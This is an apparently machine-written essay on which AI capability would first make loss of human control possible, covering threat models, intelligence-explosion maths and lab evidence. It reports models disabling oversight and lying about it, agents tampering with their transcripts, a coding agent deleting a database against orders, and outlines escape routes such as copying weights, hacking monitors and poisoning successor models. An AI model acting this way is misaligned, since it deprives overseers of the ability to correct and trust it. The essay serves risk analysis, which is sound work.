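# Which AI capability would first make loss of human control possible?

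## What would it mean for one capability to make loss of control possible?

Loss of control, in research on the safety of artificial intelligence, is a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain that control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all early figures in computing, raised the possibility. Researchers still disagree about whether it could happen. Those who think it could also disagree about which ability of AI systems would first make it possible. Five candidates come up most often:

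- automated AI research: AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour;
- offensive cyber ability: they find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without authorisation;
- superhuman persuasion: they change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders;
- weapons design: they invent or help to build weapons, above all biological ones;
- robotics with economic self-sufficiency: they keep their power, chips, data centres and factories going without human labour.

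The disagreement is partly about evidence, and partly about what "first" means and what else must be true before a capability becomes dangerous.

### Definitions and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition with the broadest backing. The report surveys the science, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. It defines loss of control as covering scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

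Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, usually called takeover, AI systems work against human oversight, for instance by disabling monitoring, concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until they depend on it too heavily to take the decisions back. A takeover requires systems that can overcome opposition, whereas gradual delegation requires only systems that people prefer to rely on. Most arguments about a decisive capability are therefore about takeover.

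The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control more loosely, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, note that current systems arguably meet this definition already. Their example is a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Control was easy to regain, so the incident falls far short of what Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

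To sort out such cases, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explain in detail how an AI system could cause harm, and kept those that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its economic cost. They placed these 12 on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used them to derive three degrees of loss of control.

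- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which is the inflation-adjusted threshold that a US government risk assessment of 2011 set for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
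- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in damage, so none of them is a mere deviation. Four end in extinction, and the others include engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. The numbers deserve some caution because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their data can't be used to distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from one that does not end. They also left out scenarios in which humanity survives but loses its power, because these are so uncertain, although many accounts of takeover describe that outcome. The scheme is still useful for ruling out cases. Loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it covers the strict degree and the upper end of the bounded one, and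 an AI system deleting a database is very little evidence about either.

### What a system needs besides ability

A capability does no harm by itself. Bengio and colleagues list three factors that would all have to be present for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in ways that undermine control, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so.

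The propensity could come from a person who deliberately directs an AI system to escape control. The more common concern is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

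The relevant features of the environment are how critical the affected processes are, what resources the system can reach, and what its operators have authorised it to do. A system with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whereas a customer service chatbot does not, however clever it is.

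Stix and colleagues describe the same dependence as developing over time. They expect society to drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause loss of control. After that, only a catalyst would be needed. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so they think the danger would remain even if the alignment problem were solved.

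Asking which capability would make loss of control possible thus means holding the other factors fixed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers do the same by treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers can make this assumption for safety planning without believing that the model is misaligned.

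Access is harder to hold fixed than goals, because some of the five candidate capabilities are ways of gaining access. A system that can break into computers does not depend on the permissions its operators gave it. A persuasive system may get people to grant it more permissions, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users this way. Careful deployment would therefore hinder a system that excels at weapons design more than one that excels at hacking.

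### Four senses of "first"

Even assuming that a misaligned system exists and has some foothold in the world, people who call one capability first or decisive may mean four different things.

The plainest meaning of "first" is earliest to arrive. But AI systems could surpass people in one of the five abilities long before loss of control becomes possible, so we can't infer which ability will first make it possible from a forecast of which will arrive earliest.

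A capability may also be *sufficient alone*, as a spare key is enough to get into a locked house. People who make strong claims about hacking or persuasion usually mean that a system with enough of that one ability would need no others, or could use it to obtain them.

Third, a capability may be *necessary to every route*, where a route is a sequence of steps that takes AI systems from being under human control to being beyond it. If people can leave an island only by ferry or plane, and both require a passport, then a passport is necessary to every route off the island. The claim that AI systems could never do without human workers unless they had robots is of this kind.

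Finally, there is the *last missing* capability. A cook who has everything for a cake except eggs can bake it as soon as the eggs arrive, though eggs are no more important to the recipe than flour. Similarly, each route to loss of control opens when the last ability it requires becomes available. The last missing capability is the one that completes the first route to open.

If one ability is sufficient alone, no other ability can be necessary to every route to loss of control. The exception is an ability that is sufficient as a starting point because it produces the others, which are still necessary later. This exception causes much confusion. Someone who says that automated AI research is enough and someone who says that AI must be able to run its own factories may agree about the whole course of events but be talking about different stages of it.

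The question of what would come *first* fits the fourth meaning best, because loss of control becomes possible when the last missing capability arrives. But this meaning is also the least stable of the four. It depends on which routes to loss of control could work and when each capability arrives, so a new forecast can change which capability qualifies even if nobody has learned anything about how dangerous either one is.

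Shevlane and colleagues think that the riskiest scenarios combine several dangerous capabilities, but they note that a user can sometimes supply a missing one, and that a system can outsource it to paid online workers or to other AI systems. For example, a system that can hire a biologist does not need a biologist's lab skills. A route to loss of control requires that the ability be available somewhere, so a list of what a single model can do may understate the abilities available to it.

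### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that forecasts should target the point of no return rather than the day on which AI systems hold visible political control. He defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. More generally, it is the moment after which humans can no longer prevent loss of control, and it may come years before anyone can see a takeover.

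Kokotajlo gave three illustrations. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, while safety techniques fall behind. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but rival factions' use of it has damaged public reasoning so badly that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

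The third case shows why the point of no return matters for comparing capabilities. In Kokotajlo's account, humans use persuasion in a way that ends the chance of prevention, without any AI system seizing anything. An ability can therefore be decisive for the point of no return even if it plays no part in the eventual takeover. Anyone who ranks the candidates by what an AI would need in an open conflict with humanity will overlook such abilities.

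Kokotajlo conceded that influence over the future may disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, a single date for the loss is only an approximation. A date is still useful when a step is hard to reverse, such as publicly releasing a model's weights, but much less useful when dependence on AI grows slowly.

### Where the candidates come from

The five candidates descend from older lists. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises what each is for:

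- intelligence amplification, with which the system improves its own intelligence;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape;
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

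Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. It is not surprising that one ability at that level might be enough to make loss of control possible, but the current debate mostly concerns lower levels. A system can be more persuasive than any living person and still be far less persuasive than all of the world's campaigners, advertisers, teachers and journalists together. Evidence that AI has passed the best human at something is therefore not evidence of a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

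Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The system then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and develops whichever superpowers it still lacks, which is why his readers often put AI research first. Next, it prepares in secret, pretends to be friendly and escapes if it has to. It acts openly only in the last phase. The point of no return would come before then, perhaps well before.

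The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the underlying premise that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the slightly bigger brains that preceded humanity's rise, but Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. His objection leaves open that some particular ability could give control, but it means that someone has to show, step by step, how each one would.

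Shevlane and colleagues drew up their list nine years after Bostrom's book, for the more practical purpose of telling developers what to test for. Its nine entries are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation means that a model can break out of its local environment, earn money, buy computing power with it and operate many other AI systems. The list is still in use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single risk category for AI with dangerous capabilities, and its description repeats every entry except long-horizon planning.

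The newest list, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only loss of control and has seven entries: agentic capabilities (acting autonomously and carrying out plans), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They say that the list is not exhaustive and that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require.

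| Candidate | Bostrom's superpowers | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Intelligence amplification | AI development | Not listed |
| Offensive cyber ability | Hacking | Cyber-offence; part of self-proliferation | Not listed |
| Superhuman persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; political strategy | Persuasion; theory of mind |
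| Weapons design | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | Not listed |
| Robotics with self-sufficiency | Economic productivity, in part | Self-proliferation, in part | Autonomous replication, in part |

The gaps in the right-hand column are smaller than they look, because Bengio and colleagues discuss some of the missing capabilities outside their list. They cover cyberattacks and biological weapons in other chapters, mainly as ways malicious people might misuse AI. They also mention that offensive abilities could help a system resist attempts to regain control, and that automated AI research could accelerate loss of control. Persuasion is the only candidate with a clear place in all three lists.

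The bottom row is the weakest match. Bostrom's economic productivity covers making money, and self-proliferation involves renting computers that human technicians maintain. Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running, also depends on people keeping the electricity on. None of the three lists includes running a power grid and a chip factory without people.

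### What every route is thought to need

Deception, situational awareness and long-term planning recur in the lists but are not among the five candidates. Situational awareness is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Researchers usually treat these three as support for every route. For example, a system that meant to escape by hacking would have to know where its weights were stored, hide its intention during testing and recover if its first attempt failed. A system that meant to develop a weapon would have to do much the same over a longer time.

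According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require systems to use several capabilities in sequence, over extended periods and in the real world. A system that could evade oversight but not carry out long plans could not take advantage of doing so. One that could plan well but not hide would face countermeasures early. One that could not persist, by copying itself or resisting attempts to stop it, would lose its progress at the first successful shutdown.

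Every route to loss of control requires planning, so planning cannot explain why one route would open before another, and it is fair to leave it off a list of rival candidates. It could still be the last missing capability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents still lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation, although the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If everything else had been in place at that time, the missing capability would have been planning, not any of the five candidates. Such judgements go out of date quickly. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, were calling control-undermining capabilities a major challenge to safety testing in practice and an early warning of loss of control.

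### How good the experimental evidence is

Researchers have often demonstrated these abilities in the laboratory, but the results are hard to interpret. For example, when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. It is unclear how much this reveals about systems that are not given such an instruction.

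In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to systematically grade the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties that threat models describe as necessary for loss of control. For each pairing of study and property, three of them independently judged whether the experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated the evidence speculative if it received any "insufficient" mark, weak if most marks called for caution, and strong if most marks were good.

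Uuk and colleagues rated six properties "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation (the coin problem), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well through loopholes), self-preservation and strategic deception. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and was the only one to keep its grade when they applied stricter standards. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that models could copy themselves, while Black and colleagues (2025) found that models fell short on the component tasks. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible".

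The label "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study was rated good on how well its results carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps none ever will be, since no responsible laboratory would, for example, let a model try to replicate itself on the open internet. The selection also favoured influential papers, which tend to report striking positive results.

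The age of the evidence is the more serious limitation. Uuk and colleagues published in 2026, but the models in their studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Their low grade for situational awareness, for example, rests largely on an experiment by Phuong and colleagues (2025) in which models failed the tests, and on the worry that apparent self-knowledge may be memorised text. Bengio and colleagues, with slightly later evidence, report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. The two findings partly concern different abilities, since a model can recognise a test without knowing much about its own workings. But recognising the test is what matters for evading oversight, so the low grade is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

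The grades are also only indirect evidence for choosing among the five candidates. Uuk and colleagues graded persuasion but not automated AI research, hacking, weapons design or robotics. They did not combine the eight grades into a single estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together.

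## Would automated AI research come first because it produces the other capabilities?

Bostrom's takeover story depends on intelligence amplification, an older idea. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Current versions of the argument don't require a single program to rewrite its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. Its defining feature is that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for making more.

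There are two reasons to think automated AI research would come first. First, AI research might accelerate so much that systems would acquire hacking, persuasion and engineering skills before anyone could adapt the safeguards. Second, a misaligned system that does the research could influence how developers train its successors, even if research did not accelerate.

### How faster research would lead to other abilities

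Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a detailed account of the speed argument. The 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Their account has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, and each generation does more of the work, faster and better.
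2. The effective research workforce grows far beyond what any company could hire, because a developer can run many copies of one system.
3. This workforce improves AI software, which includes algorithms, data and code. Developers can put the improved systems to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.
4. The improved systems overtake human experts in most other fields.
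5. Threats develop faster than protection against them.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ.

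How far safeguards would fall behind depends on the field. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers, so they might keep pace. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Laws and institutions can also take years to set up.

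Kokotajlo and four co-authors give a timetable for such a sequence in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. Its research supplement begins with a "superhuman coder", which can fully automate research engineering. According to the summary in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the median forecast is that a "superintelligent AI researcher" arrives eight months after the superhuman coder. This AI exceeds the best human expert by twice as much as that expert exceeds the median one at a leading AI company. Five months later, AI would be superintelligent at every cognitive task, which would include hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

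The forecast starts from how long people would need without AI help, then shortens that time because AI systems would be doing the work. A reader commenting on the newsletter Interconnects puts the time without AI help at perhaps five years for the step from superhuman coders to AI that can do all of AI research. Davidson and Houlden calculate that the first eight months would contain about six years of progress at recent rates. In their own model, the probability of anything faster than the *AI 2027* median is about 20%.

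### The mathematics of the software feedback loop

Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Automation leads to lasting acceleration only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is roughly how much AI capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

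Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so the workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Meanwhile, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the growth in effort by the growth in workforce gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

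If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times the effort of the one before, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes 71% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.2, the third takes three and the fifth takes 1.5. After these five doublings, which take about 17 months in total, the software is 32 times as efficient.

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times the effort of the one before but has only twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long. The doublings take six months, one year, two years, four years and eight years, and the same 32-fold improvement takes fifteen and a half years. AI systems are improving AI in both examples, but progress slows when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

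Taken literally, an *r* of 2 would produce infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible. *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching those limits. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation:

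dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour, which grows in proportion to *A* under full automation. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps when people or AI systems work in parallel. In this version *r* is λ/β, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

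Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *r* is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent figure for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast. But a λ above 1 is generous, because it means doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

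### Estimates of r

The main published estimates come from Forethought, where Davidson works, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In Epoch's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort first by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and then by using the growth of OpenAI's computing power and staff since late 2022.

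| Source | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Data on research effort, with adjustments for limited computing power and smarter AI | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers in three fields | Central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | Just under 1, from their growth rates |
| Ho and Whitfill | The estimates above, with a discount for fixed computing power | All below 1 |

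The central estimates from papers seem to support acceleration, but the uncertainty is large. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1. The other two extend down to 0.73 and 0.38.

Counting papers also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which computer vision researchers developed. The OpenAI figures leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort at companies, in which case the true *r* would be higher than their estimate. But computing power and software improved together over the period the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have depended on bigger computers. That would make the estimate of *r* too high.

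How much progress happens before the loop fades depends on more than *r*, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate the jump in speed at the moment of full automation. They expect software progress to become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, an eightfold jump would give four years of total progress in one year if the pace then held steady. They conclude that the loop has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

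Much of the 60% therefore depends on the initial jump. If *r* were slightly below 1, there would be no runaway process, but for a year or two progress could still be too fast for laws and safety testing to keep up.

### Computing power and experiment time

Automated researchers would need computers for running their experiments as well as for running themselves, and millions of extra researchers would have to share the same machines. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model, research output depends on labour, with a weight of one third, and computing power, with a weight of two thirds. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour raises research input by only 26%. Labour's weight of one third divides every estimate of *r* by three, which is why the last row of the table is below 1.

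Extra labour may be even less useful than that. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu consider the case where labour and computing power are complements, so more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Computing power then limits total research input, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would require each software improvement to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have set it off, and historical estimates give no sign of this.

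Even if compute limits how fast software can progress, that limit could be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic formula in which compute and research labor are moderately complementary. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but progress could become several times faster long before it reached such a limit. Compute bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to predictions of unlimited growth than to the claim that safeguards could fall behind.

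The most important question is whether researchers have to test new ideas at the scale of the largest models. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as those models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and better predictions would reduce the need for large ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power at AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

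Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured improvement in software may come from better data, or from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. If so, automated researchers could invent better algorithms but lack the computing power to benefit from them. But developers may have favoured algorithms that help more at larger scales only because they expected computing power to grow, and they might find other kinds if it stopped growing.

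A large training run can also take three months or more, so the eight months between the first two milestones in *AI 2027* would leave time for only two complete three-month runs. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much of it these methods could avoid.

### The evidence of 2026

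AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also has an index of the research that its Claude models "lead", meaning they complete it with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. This increase is large, though the exact numbers may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

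Neither figure measures the speed of research. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a growing AI contribution does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. By this they mean that better AI would keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiplied three quantities:

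- the return to research effort, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year;
- the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many tests;
- the effect of more capable AI on research effort.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. On their figures, raising the index by one point takes a roughly 15% improvement in algorithmic efficiency, so each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

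They found no good direct measurement of that return, so they made a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

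The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up human tasks speeds up only part of research. In a separate survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 18 months can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

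A different test is whether AI systems can do research without people choosing the solution for them. In most evaluations, an agent tries to improve a fixed score, and AI systems often beat human experts at this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the less well-defined parts of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, separate credit for experiments, and web access. Those researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

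The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions at first, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The agents asked other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. They finished early and spent less than half their budgets.

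Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software tools and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original setup caused them. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models.

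Other evidence suggests that research judgement is improving. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing a good next step is easier than noticing after three days that a whole project has gone wrong. In September, GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

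These weaknesses could limit how much AI accelerates research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a process with two necessary parts that cost the same. If AI makes one part free but can't improve the other, the process becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other part. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the algorithms that are easy to test, then slows down when it reaches those that are harder to test.

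Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a spurt turns into something larger. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI did report, however, that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

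### Influence over successor systems

A misaligned system that does AI research has an unusual opportunity to corrupt the next system, because its developer asks it to work on that system. OpenAI says that it uses AI agents in training, evaluating and securing future models. Such an agent might alter training data, weaken a test or leave a flaw in the monitoring software. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors in this way. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice sabotage and would gradually lose the expertise to recognise it.

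This danger does not depend on *r*. Even if research slowed down, a compromised successor could help train another one. The developer would give them all computers and access, so the system would not have to break out of anything. The danger arises if the system has enough responsibility for the work and is checked too little by people or by AI systems independent of it.

It also requires the technical skill to give a model particular goals. Nobody has a reliable method for this, and a misaligned system trying to pass its own goals to a successor would face the same difficulty as developers do. It might produce a model whose goals differed from both its own and the developers'. Weakening oversight would be easier and might be enough to cause loss of control, but the original system would not necessarily benefit.

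Chan and colleagues give no example of a system that has sabotaged its successor, but they describe OpenAI agents that acted outside the scope of a security test in 2026 and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This shows that agents may interfere with the records people use to oversee them. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could do all the engineering, so they may already have much of the skill needed to insert a flaw. But they lost track of instructions within six days, so they would probably struggle to pursue a hidden plan through several generations of models.

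### From better AI to control over the world

A system that excels at AI research would still need other abilities to control anything outside the data centre. Even the very short scenario in TakeoverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes self-improvement leading to autonomy, resources and influence. The speed argument therefore assumes that progress in AI research carries over to the abilities a takeover would require.

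Cunningham and colleagues doubt that gains from automated AI research would carry over evenly to other capabilities. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could become far better at making algorithms efficient while improving slowly at work that has little data or no quick way to check results. But a narrow system might also discover an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

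Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* raises a different doubt, arguing that AI is getting more reliable at many tasks rather than superhuman at a few, and that even much better coding systems will work under largely the same constraints as today's software. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also accept that superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

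If progress is uneven, the order in which the other abilities appear should depend partly on how quickly a system can find out whether it has succeeded. An attempt to break into a test computer gives a clear result within minutes or hours. Feedback is slower for persuasion, biology and robotics, because they require people's reactions, laboratory work and tests in the physical world. Automated research would then improve hacking before the other candidates, unless developers found good simulations for them.

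The speed argument thus supports automated AI research as a starting point, but not as the last missing capability. Loss of control would become possible only when one of the resulting abilities was good enough, and AI systems that could already hack well enough would not need an intelligence explosion first. The access argument differs because developers would themselves deploy the compromised successors. If people could no longer detect or correct the sabotage, they could permanently lose control while AI was still worse than the best humans at hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

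## Could hacking alone put an AI beyond human control?

Some people think hacking alone would be enough, because a system that can break into computers can take any access that people withhold. Whether they are right depends on what the system could gain by breaking in and what it would need to keep those gains.

### What hacking could gain, and how an AI could keep it

Hacking could free a model from its developer's control. A company can normally stop its model because it owns or rents the computers the model runs on. If the model copied its weights to outside machines, switching off the original would no longer be enough. But the copy would need hardware powerful enough to run it, a way to pay for that hardware or hide on it, and somewhere else to go when the hardware's owner noticed. Researchers test these skills separately from hacking, as autonomous replication.

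A model could also escape control while still running on the developer's machines, by breaking into the software that monitors it. The developer would keep paying for electricity and repairs, but the model would have to deceive the staff for as long as it needed the machines.

Hacking could also provide money and computing power if an AI stole funds, extorted companies or used other people's cloud accounts. To spend the money, it would have to pass identity checks and deal with suppliers, or find people to do so. Stolen computing power lasts only until the owner notices the bill. Keeping either would take planning and a lot of deception.

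Finally, an AI could hack into the computers that control power grids, water supplies, factories or weapons. Disrupting these systems is much easier than running them, and an AI that shut down a power grid might also shut down the data centres it runs on. To keep control of infrastructure for long, it would need robots or willing workers to maintain the equipment, or enough skill at threats and bargaining to get the existing engineers to cooperate.

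### Amodei's warning about the internet

The boldest recent claim about hacking comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027.

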